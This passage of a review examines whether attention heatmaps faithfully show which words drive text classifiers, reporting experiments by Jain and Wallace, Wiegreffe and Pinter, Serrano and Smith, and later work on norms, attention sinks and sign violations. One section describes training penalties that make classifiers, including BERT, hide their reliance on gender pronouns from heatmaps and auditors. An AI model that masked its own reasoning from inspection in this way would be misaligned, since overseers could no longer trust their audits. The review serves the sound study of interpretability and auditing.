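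They then used Kendall's τ to measure how well the two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the toy review, attention and leave-one-out agree on two of the three pairs and disagree about "film" and "superb", so τ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. Because TVD ignores direction, "film" counts as the second most important word even though deleting it *raises* the probability. Lyu and colleagues describe a stricter check in which the sign must also match, so removing a feature that supposedly supports the label should lower the model's confidence in that label.

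Jain and Wallace made the same comparison with gradients, computed with the attention weights held fixed. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes very slightly. In the toy classifier, if each word's vector comes from a simple lookup table, the gradient for a word is proportional to its weight times its word score. These products are 0.90 for "superb", 0.12 for "film" and −0.10 for "overlong", so ranking the words by gradient size gives the same order as before. But the gradient for "film" is positive, whereas deleting "film" raises the probability, because deletion moves weight to "superb" and the gradient calculation keeps the weights fixed.

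*Order in the Court* (2021) calls this approach "agreement as evaluation". When two methods disagree, either could be wrong, and Jain and Wallace say they don't regard leave-one-out or gradients as the truth. They also admit that a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary ranking may lower τ. Deletion tests have a similar problem. Lyu and colleagues point out that scoring an explanation by deletion implicitly treats deletion as the correct explanation method.

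### Counterfactual checks

Deleting words can produce out-of-distribution text, unlike anything in the training data, which may change a prediction for reasons unrelated to the deleted words. An alternative is to replace a word with another that fits. If "superb" made the review positive, then "film dreadful overlong" should be negative. Suppose "dreadful" has a word score of −3.0 and the same attention score as "superb". The sum is 0.12 − 0.90 − 0.10 = −0.88, and the probability falls to 0.293. Replacing "film" in the original review with "movie", which has a word score of 0.1, gives 0.703, almost no change. A reader who trusted the heatmap would have expected replacing "film" to have the larger effect.

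What this kind of check can show depends on the replacement word. Substituting "dreadful" shows that the classifier responds to the difference between praise and condemnation at that position. To show how much the praise itself contributed, the replacement would need to be a neutral word such as "recent".

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, use a numerical relative of this check, which measures how well importance scores predict the effects of many small changes:

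unfaithfulness = E[(Φ · ε − (h(x) − h(x − ε)))²]

Here h is the model's output, ε is a small random change to the input x, and E is the average over many such changes. The importance scores Φ predict that the output will change by Φ · ε, and the formula squares the difference between this prediction and the actual change. Unlike a ranking test, it penalises scores that have the right order but the wrong size.

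### Replacing the weights

Deleting a word from an attention model's input removes the word's vector and increases the weights on the other words. To study the weights alone, researchers keep all the word vectors and substitute different weights. Equal weights of 1/3 give the toy review a score of 0.73 and a probability of 0.676, which is 0.04 below the original. This one substitution is not enough to show that the learned weights hardly matter.

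Jain and Wallace instead shuffled each text's learned weights among its words 100 times at random and took the median change in the output. The weights in the toy review can be arranged in five other ways, which give probabilities from 0.440 to 0.853 and a median change of 0.138. The output therefore does depend on which word gets which weight, and using equal weights just happens to produce a similar total.

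They also searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the learned ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ μ) + ½ KL(β ‖ μ), where μ = (α + β) / 2

KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p / q). JSD is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. In the toy review, weights of 0, 0.48 and 0.52 give exactly the original score of 0.92. The JSD between these weights and the original ones is about 0.30, and the new heatmap is blank on "film" and darkest on "overlong". Jain and Wallace argue that if such different heatmaps fit the same output, we can't say that the model made its prediction *because* it attended to particular words.

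Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that these alternatives are unsurprising. A two-class output is a single number, while the average film review in one of the datasets has 179 words. Because the weights must sum to 1, 178 of them can vary freely, and matching the output removes only one of those degrees of freedom. They also object that the alternative weights didn't come from the trained model, which might be unable to produce them. Jain and Wallace concede that their adversarial weights may be unlikely under the model's own attention mechanism. The experiment therefore shows what the output layer would do with other weights. This is relevant to whether a heatmap is the *only* possible account of an output, but it can't show that the learned weights played no part in producing that output.

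A researcher can replace a learned adjacency matrix in the same way, by making its entries equal, shuffling them or drawing them at random, and then run the trained classifier again. Because training produced the edges of a learned graph, deleting one also changes the weights, not the input, even when a paper reports it as Fidelity+.

### Changing the training

Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted the alternative weights to come from a complete model that works on every text. They trained an adversary, model a, to imitate the predictions ŷ of the original model b while using different attention weights α:

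loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ × KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Training minimises this loss, and a larger λ favours weights that differ more from the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter varied λ to plot how much the predictions worsen as the attention weights move away from the originals. They also trained eight ordinary models that differed only in their random starting values. If ordinary retraining changes the weights as much as adversarial training does, the size of the adversary's change is unremarkable.

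Another of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests keeps attention weights uniform from the start of training. If the resulting classifier is as accurate as the original, the task doesn't need learned attention, and they would exclude that task from the debate. However, a classifier trained with learned attention may still rely on it, even when the task doesn't require it.

They also imposed the original model's attention weights on a simpler classifier that processes each word independently of its neighbours. If the simpler classifier performs better with these weights than with uniform weights or weights it learns itself, the original model's weights contain useful information about which words matter for the task. But they could still be a poor account of how the original model reached a particular prediction.

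*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), the best-known retraining test for images. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The researchers replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, train networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure accuracy on altered test images. They train five networks for each setting to average out random variation. The faster accuracy falls, the better the method is supposed to be. For comparison, they also rank pixels at random and with an edge detector.

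An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows why retraining is needed. The network was right on 76.68% of the original images. With 90% of the pixels replaced at random, the same network was right on only 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, and the remaining pixels still contained most of the useful information.

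A simulation with 16 input features, 4 of them informative, also included the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Removing features in that order without retraining the model quickly lowered accuracy, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

Retraining creates a different problem, because the new network isn't the one that needs explaining. Suppose positive reviews usually contain both "superb" and "masterpiece", and the original classifier uses only "superb". If researchers remove "superb" from every review, a new classifier can learn "masterpiece" instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would make "superb" look unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if accuracy does not fall, the removed inputs may have been either useless or redundant. If it does fall, they consider it very likely,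 though not certain, that the original model used those inputs. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR reveals more about the dataset's key features than about one particular model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR favours blurry heatmaps.

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by adding a known clue to the training data. Lyu and colleagues describe a procedure in which researchers first reassign the labels of reviews at random, so that nothing in the text predicts them. They then change every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. Any classifier that does better than chance must be using the articles, so a faithful heatmap has to highlight them. Lyu and colleagues recommend tests of this type, but passing one doesn't guarantee that a method is faithful on ordinary data, where the useful clues are more complex.

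They also consider it sensible to randomise the model's parameters and see whether the explanation changes. An edge detector fails this check because it produces the same picture for any model. Attention pooling can fail too if the researcher randomises only the output layer. The toy words would then get new word scores, but the heatmap would stay the same because the network computes attention weights without θ.

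### What the tests take for granted

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions beneath the tests in use, and they stress that they don't necessarily endorse them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If it holds, a method is unfaithful when it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. This is why a trained adversary can count as evidence against attention. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption, using sorting algorithms as an example. One program may sort a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item, and another by sorting each half and merging the halves. The two programs always produce the same output, but a faithful explanation of one would be false of the other. Similarly, an adversary's unusual attention weights might accurately describe an unusual model.

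The *prediction assumption* is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Tests of stability rely on this assumption. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, for example, attached two random nodes to a graph without changing the informative part, and measured how much the quality of the explanation changed. Jacovi and Goldberg also place Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights under this assumption. Lyu and colleagues give a counterexample with two photographs of cats that differ only in the length of the fur. A classifier could recognise one cat by its body shape and the other by its ears, with equal confidence. The correct heatmaps would then differ, so a method that gave the same heatmap for both photographs would be wrong about at least one of them.

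The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Tests that delete highlighted words rely on it, and it fails even in the toy classifier. Deleting "film" raises the probability by 0.166, and deleting "superb" lowers it by 0.208. If these effects were independent, deleting both words would lower the probability by 0.042. Deleting both actually lowers it by 0.446, because all the weight moves to "overlong".

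Edges in a graph interact in a similar way. Suppose a signal of 5 reaches node c from node a through node b, along two edges of strength 1. Deleting either edge removes the whole signal, so each seems to contribute 5, but deleting both also removes only 5. The network multiplies the two edge strengths, so no pair of separate scores can describe the effect of every deletion. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, in a common type of GNN with more than one round of message passing, the output is not even locally linear in the edges. They therefore recommend non-linear explanations for edges, although drawings of learned graphs usually show a single score per edge.

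## Do attention weights show which words a text classifier relies on?

In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested the common assumption that heavily weighted words are responsible for a prediction. They knew of no earlier formal test. Within a year, other groups had extended and disputed their experiments. The two sides' results overlap a good deal, although the titles *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation* suggest a contradiction.

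Most classifiers in the debate used a bidirectional long short-term memory network (LSTM) followed by one attention layer. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the words so far. A bidirectional LSTM does this from both ends, so the vector it produces at each word can contain information from anywhere in the text. The attention layer then pools these vectors, as in the toy review.

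### Weak correlations and interchangeable heatmaps

Jain and Wallace trained bidirectional LSTMs to judge film reviews, find reports of drug side effects in tweets, sort news and newsgroup posts by topic, and recognise diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries. Other models answered questions about a text or decided whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained models with a simple encoder that computes each word's vector from that word alone. The table gives the average Kendall's τ between attention weights and two other importance scores, gradients and leave-one-out, with a range where the average differs between classes.

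| Task | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | Simple encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
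| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank just over two-thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. On IMDb, the correlation was statistically significant for nearly every review, so the two rankings are related, but only loosely.

Jain and Wallace argue that noise from irrelevant words can't fully explain the low values. That noise would also affect the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Jain and Wallace concede that attention may still agree with the other scores about the few most important words, and that nobody has established how high τ should be.

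Attention weights agree better with gradient and deletion measures with the simple encoder partly because both measures of a word's effect on the score then equal its attention weight multiplied by another factor. In an LSTM, a word also changes the vectors at other positions, so its effect does not depend only on that product.

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept the vectors. In many texts, shuffling the weights barely changed the output even though one word had a large weight. In the negative review where "waste" stood out, the median change was 0.006. They also found other weights for that review that highlight "was" and give the same output, a 0.01 probability of a positive review. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the output. Across the datasets, their search often found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum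 of 0.69, but which changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

When a classifier is confident, that tolerance allows large changes in its summed score. A score of 4.6 gives a probability of 0.990, and 9.2 gives 0.9999, so the score can double while the probability moves by less than 0.01. Some of the alternative weights may therefore have changed the classifier's score considerably while barely changing its probability.

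Diabetes was an exception. When the classifier predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling the weights changed the prediction substantially, and the search rarely found very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few specific words in a summary reveal the diagnosis. Summaries for patients without diabetes have no comparable words, and changing the weights had little effect on those predictions. A heatmap for a positive prediction may therefore deserve more trust than one for a negative prediction by the same classifier.

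### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith used an easier test. They examined only whether the weights identify the important *vectors* entering the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors describe. To do this, they set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

Their main classifiers pooled words into sentence vectors, then pooled those vectors into a document vector. In the tests, they changed only the sentence weights. The table shows how often the predicted class changed after they removed one sentence.

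| Dataset | Most attended sentence removed | Random other sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions, 10 topics | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDb reviews, 10 ratings | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon reviews, 5 ratings | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp reviews, 5 ratings | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Removing the most attended sentence changed the predicted class two to five times as often as removing a random one, so the weights contain information about which sentences matter. But in 85% to 91% of documents, removing the most attended sentence didn't change the prediction. Serrano and Smith point out that several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. An unchanged prediction therefore doesn't prove that the classifier didn't use the removed sentence.

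They next removed items one after another, from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with a random order and with ranking by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight. Attention usually needed fewer removals than the random order. But in 10 of the 16 classifiers with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

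Part of the gradient's advantage must come from distinguishing evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it. A sentence that counts against the predicted class can have a large attention weight, and removing it strengthens the prediction, as deleting "film" did in the toy review. Ranking by attention removes such a sentence early, while ranking by gradient leaves it until late. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better if "important" meant pushing towards any class, not only the predicted one. Their result still counts against the usual reading of a heatmap, in which the dark parts support the label.

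*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) reports that classifiers combining a recurrent encoder with attention over single words in some cases kept their decisions even after more than 90% of the attention weights were removed. If several hundred words have to be removed to change a decision, that set of words is of little use as an explanation, even if every one of them was needed.

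In classifiers without an encoder, decisions changed after far fewer items were removed, and attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. These classifiers were less accurate, by about three to six percentage points when attention worked directly on words. Serrano and Smith's summary that attention "noisily predicts" importance fits these results better than the flat claim that attention is not explanation.

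### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four checks

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but disputed the experiments with alternative weights. They objected that no trained model had produced those weights. They also rejected the demand for a unique heatmap, since attention could be one of several valid explanations. Jain and Wallace had already answered the second objection by arguing that if several explanations are plausible, a model should highlight all of them.

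The reply is persuasive on this point. Other attention weights could have produced the same decision, but that doesn't change which weights the classifier used. The alternatives do show that readers are wrong to infer, as they often do, that the classifier would have decided differently if it had attended to other words.

In a talk on the paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter set out three conditions for treating attention as a faithful explanation. It should be necessary for good performance, hard to manipulate, and useful outside the network that produced it. They tested necessity with uniform weights, and attention failed this test on the two topic tasks. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 for world against business news and from 0.942 to 0.934 for hockey against baseball. They dropped both tasks from further tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Hockey against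 baseball had also given Jain and Wallace their weakest correlations, but the remaining tasks include IMDb, diabetes and anaemia, where the correlations were modest.

When they retrained the classifiers from different random starting values, the weights on SST stayed surprisingly stable. On the diabetes data, the weights for patients without the disease varied widely between runs, so the very different heatmaps Jain and Wallace had found for those patients were not unusual.

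The next table compares F1 scores, including those of the trained adversaries, on the four remaining tasks. The fourth column shows the adversaries that classified best among those whose weights had an average JSD above 0.4 from the original weights. The last column shows the adversaries at the strongest penalty setting or close to the maximum JSD.

| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Adversary, JSD 0.41–0.51 | Adversary, JSD 0.65–0.69 |
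|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.643 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.872 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.885 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.811 |

Complete, working classifiers can therefore have very different attention weights and almost the same predictions, which confirms part of what Jain and Wallace had claimed. Moving the weights almost as far as possible clearly reduced performance on the two medical tasks, where the adversaries did worse than classifiers with uniform weights, but reduced it by at most two points on the film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate, but considerably less easy than the earlier search suggested. For a review beginning "brilliant and moving performances", that search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while their trained adversary still gave several words weights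 above 0.1.

The last check gives F1 scores for the simpler, word-by-word classifier with different sets of weights.

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

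On every task, the simple classifier did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself, so the LSTM's weights are far from arbitrary. It did much worse with the adversary's weights, except on anaemia, where those weights were also closer to the LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training finds something meaningful about the words, and that an adversary can't easily replace it.

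The comparison is complicated because the IMDb adversary reached an F1 of 0.905, while the simple classifier reached only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The weights worked well with the adversary's own vectors but badly with isolated words, so they may accurately describe which vectors the adversary combined and still mislead anyone who reads them as weights on words.

In *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, Amini and Kosseim (2022) later trained adversaries with a formula that gives equal importance to keeping predictions similar and making attention different. Across six of the same datasets, the LSTM adversaries had almost entirely different attention weights, but their predictions moved by only 1% to 12% of the largest possible change. The predictions of simple classifiers without context moved much more, by 19% to 42%, and on IMDb the adversary's F1 fell to 0.16.

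Amini and Kosseim also built artificial reviews of 50 to 100 words in which one word expressed an opinion and every other word was "something". An LSTM adversary could still reach an average F1 of 0.95 with attention weights almost completely different from the original model's. Redundancy can't explain this result because the reviews had so few informative words, so the LSTM must have moved the information to other positions.

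They score attention's faithfulness by dividing the change in predictions by the change in attention. This score is closer to a measure of uniqueness. When every word in the artificial reviews was informative, the score was almost zero even for the simple classifiers, because any selection of words gave the right answer. The original weights could still have correctly shown which words the original classifier used.

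### Classifiers trained to produce misleading heatmaps

Pruthi and colleagues asked whether a developer could deliberately keep certain words out of a heatmap while the classifier went on using them. They chose a set of "impermissible" words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on impermissible words)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69λ when these words receive half the attention and 0.01λ when they receive 1%. The classifier can reduce the penalty by using other words or by using the same words without giving them large attention weights.

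To tell these possibilities apart, Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks where the impermissible words were needed for high accuracy. In one, pronouns alone determined whether a biography was labelled "female" or "male". In another, they attached a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review and made the whole review impermissible, so the only permitted words were irrelevant to the label. The table shows accuracy, with the share of attention on the impermissible words in brackets.

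| Task and classifier | Words removed | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician, LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| Gender of biography, LSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (below 0.000001%) |
| Review plus distractor, LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |
| Review plus distractor, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (below 0.01%) |

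The gender result is the clearest because a classifier can't reach 100% accuracy on that task without the pronouns, so it must have used words that were blank in its heatmap. Their information had either spread to neighbouring vectors before pooling or, in a classifier without an encoder, grown stronger to offset the small weights. On the reviews, the LSTM lost accuracy but BERT, a larger transformer, did not. Pruthi and colleagues speculate that the LSTM was too small to meet both goals.

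An auditor of BERT might inspect each of its attention heads instead of their average. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also penalised whichever head gave the impermissible words the most attention. On the biographies of doctors, the largest share of attention that any head gave these words fell from 99.7% to below 0.001%, and accuracy stayed at about 97%. In the small human study described earlier, no participant suspected that gender had influenced the predictions of the LSTM trained with the penalty.

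A regulator therefore can't accept a heatmap as proof that a classifier ignores gender, at least when the developer controls the training. The ordinary LSTM put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns when they determined the label, so its heatmap would have shown the reliance that the penalty later hid. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading heatmaps.

### Does changing the weights establish a cause?

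Grimsley and colleagues conclude that attention can't provide causal explanations at all, a stronger conclusion than anyone drew from the experiments. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. To show that one variable explains another, a researcher makes a "surgical" intervention, changing the first variable while holding the other relevant causes fixed.

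Grimsley and colleagues argue that no surgical intervention on attention is possible, meaning that attention cannot be changed in isolation. The weights come from earlier layers, which also shape the vectors that the weights multiply. The experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith changed the weights without controlling the rest of the model. Grimsley and colleagues agree that attention is not explanation, but say this is true by definition, not because of those experiments.

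They recommend other kinds of explanation, such as mathematical ones. In the classic example, nobody can cross each of the bridges of Königsberg exactly once in a single walk, and the structure of a graph explains why without citing any chain of causes.

The claim of impossibility is too strong, because a researcher can change only the attention weights and leave every word vector and output parameter unchanged. Jain and Wallace did this, so their experiment measures the causal effect of the weights on the output with the vectors held fixed.

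Grimsley and colleagues are right that this effect is usually not what a heatmap's reader wants to know, which is how a *word* affected the prediction. Because a word influences its own attention weight, the weights of other words and the vectors at many positions, measuring its effect requires changing the word itself. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes the 2019 findings as a reason researchers later moved from looking at attention patterns to disabling or altering attention heads and measuring what happens.

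### Why use attention when other methods exist?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) thought the dispute had skipped the question of why anyone would choose attention over input saliency methods, which already existed and were designed to find the input words that matter most for a prediction. Most papers on attention as explanation had that same goal. Their implied reader was a developer, who cares more about faithfulness than plausibility.

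Some saliency methods delete or blank out a word, and others use gradients. Multiplying the gradient for a word by the word's vector estimates how much the word contributed. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the inputs of each layer in turn, working back to the words.

Gradients can mislead when a classifier is certain. Suppose its probability for a class is 1 / (1 + e^(−10x)), where x is the strength of a clue. At x = 1, the probability is 0.99995 but the gradient is only 0.0005, so the clue looks irrelevant. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over many steps from a neutral baseline to the real input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a baseline of x = 0, the result is 0.49995, which is the full rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.99995.

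Bastings and Filippova mainly argue that saliency methods usually follow the entire computation from the words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. They find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients, since a developer who trusts gradients could use them directly. Attention is not much more convenient either, because computing gradients takes one line of code and one additional backward pass through the network.

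Bibal and colleagues, in their survey of the debate, give two reasons for using attention as an explanation. First, a classifier already learns attention weights to improve its performance, so it would be useful if they could also serve as explanations without an extra tool. Second, the debate has led researchers to develop attention that explains better. Neither is a reason to expect ordinary attention to be more faithful than saliency, and faithfulness is what matters to the developer in Bastings and Filippova's argument.

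Their recommendation is sound for that developer, but it doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. They acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable, that deleting words creates unfamiliar inputs, and that scores for single words can't describe how the words interact. Bibal and colleagues also report that *Order in the Court* compared attention with five such methods and found only slight agreement among all of them. A developer who switches from attention to saliency still has to choose a method and test it on their classifier.

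Attention may also have other uses. Bastings and Filippova mention a study in which people completed a task faster with attention trained on human markings than with random or ordinary attention. They also think it is worth studying what attention heads do inside a transformer, which is a different question from which words decided one prediction.

### Other tasks and later models

Classifying single texts, the task used most in this debate, may have been a poor choice. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) suggesting that attention over a single text acts only as a gate that lets more or less of each vector through. In tasks with two texts, such as translation or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, altering the weights harmed performance much more, and attention agreed better with other importance scores. Jain and Wallace's figures don't show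 this pattern clearly. Their correlations were among the lowest for questions about news articles, and were about the same for pairs of sentences as for film reviews.

Even when a model needs attention to perform well, a developer can change how the weights are distributed. Pruthi and colleagues trained English-to-German translation models and measured quality by BLEU, a score of overlap with reference translations. The ordinary model scored 24.4, compared with 18.5 with uniform weights and 14.9 without attention. A mild penalty reduced the attention on the matching English words from 20.6% to 7.0%, but the model still scored 23.7.

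Nearly all of these numbers come from recurrent classifiers built in 2019 or soon afterwards, with one layer of attention over the final vectors. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-headed attention and attention in earlier layers might behave differently. The version of BERT that Pruthi and colleagues used has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a researcher must choose or combine some of its 144 sets of weights to get a heatmap to test. The numbers from the LSTMs don't carry over to such models, but attention and causal effect can also differ in a transformer. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines one trained on a number theory problem and reports that the input position with the largest causal effect received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head examined.

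## Why can a heavily weighted input have little influence?

In the toy review, "film" has an attention weight of 0.6 but adds only 0.12 to the summed score, while "superb" has a weight of 0.3 and adds 0.90, because the weights multiply very different word scores. Trained classifiers can show the same mismatch for several other reasons. Researchers have proposed corrections for most of them, but no single correction removes every cause.

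### Short vectors and ignored directions

An attention layer multiplies each word's vector by that word's attention weight and sums the results, so a word with a large weight adds almost nothing if its vector is close to zero. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) therefore measures the length, or norm, of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

Kobayashi and colleagues examined BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input contains a special separator after each paragraph. Earlier researchers had noticed that the separator gets large attention weights, although changing those weights barely affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vector tends to be short where its weight is large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words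 also have less influence in BERT because their vectors are shorter, not because their weights are smaller. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06).

A norm has no direction, though, and a long vector may point somewhere that makes no difference. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account. Let v_j be the vector at position j, α_j its attention weight and o the output of the attention layer:

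contribution of j = α_j × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v_j)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions sum to 1, and a vector that opposes the output has a negative contribution.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They ranked the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each text, set the vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Raw attention gave the worst ranking. Including the norms improved it, and including direction improved it further.

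Both corrections can still misjudge a word's influence, because they compare the word with the output of one attention layer and not with the final prediction. Suppose each word in the toy review has a vector of two numbers, and the output layer uses only the first number.

| Word | Attention weight | Vector | Norm of weighted vector | Contribution to pooled vector | Contribution to class score |
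|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.6 | (0.2, 4) | 2.40 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| superb | 0.3 | (3, 0) | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| overlong | 0.1 | (−1, 0) | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

"Film" dominates the pooled vector, but mostly through a number that the output layer doesn't use. In the toy classifier, multiplying by the output parameters θ corrects for this. A transformer has many non-linear steps after most of its attention weights, so it has no single θ to multiply by, and researchers use gradients as a local substitute.

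### Tokens that absorb attention

Softmax weights sum to 1, so an attention head must put its weight somewhere, even when no word is useful to it. In a simple experiment in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a single head was trained to output nothing for flagged inputs and reproduce all the others. It learned to send the attention of flagged inputs to a token whose vector had shrunk almost to zero.

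Large language models often use the first token of a text this way, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. Across the models in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the sink's vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than other vectors in the same head. A heatmap of one of these heads would be darkest on a token that carries no information about the text.

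A sink with a zero vector adds no content to a head's output, but it controls how large that output is. If the sink gets 0.9 of the head's attention, the words share the other 0.1. Deleting the sink makes the words' weights sum to 1 again, and the head's output becomes ten times as large.

Some sinks may also do more than this. Cunningham and Muça Cirone find that sink vectors tend to point against those of other tokens, and argue that they suppress weak signals. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) also reports that the vectors are short but structured, and warns against treating them as redundant. Developers can reduce a model's dependence on sinks by adding a gate after the softmax, one of the remedies in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). But this changes the model, so it can't explain an existing one.

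### Weights without a sign

"Overlong" has a positive attention weight in the toy review, although it counts against the positive label. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Norms have the same limitation. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The classifier labels it negative, but attention gives both phrases positive scores.

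Their test checks the sign of an explanation's strongest claim. For each input x, they take the item x\* with the largest score w in absolute value, remove it, and record the change in the probability of the predicted class:

ΔC = m(x) − m(x \ x\*)

A positive score w should mean that removing the item lowers the model's confidence. If w and ΔC, the drop in confidence, have opposite signs, the explanation fails, and Liu and colleagues call this a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an item: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask.

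They compared nine explanation methods on nine datasets for tasks such as classifying sentiment, classifying topics and answering questions about images. One method, attention times gradient, multiplies each weight by the rate at which the predicted class's output changes with that weight. If we use the summed score as the output in the toy review, this gives 0.12, 0.90 and −0.10, so "superb" ranks first and "overlong" gets the correct sign. The table shows average violation rates.

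| Explanation | Models other than transformers | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector norm | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention × gradient, combined over all layers | – | 21.2% |

In the two transformers, which answered questions about images, raw attention did barely better than random scores. Even the best method got the sign of its top item wrong about a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues also found that violations became more common as they added non-linear layers to the simpler models.

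The gradient's sign explains only part of its advantage. On Yelp reviews, the violation rate was 31% for raw attention and 2% for attention times gradient. Using only the gradient's sign gave 16%, and using only its size gave 15%, even though all the scores were then positive. The gradient's size evidently helps to select a word that supports the prediction.

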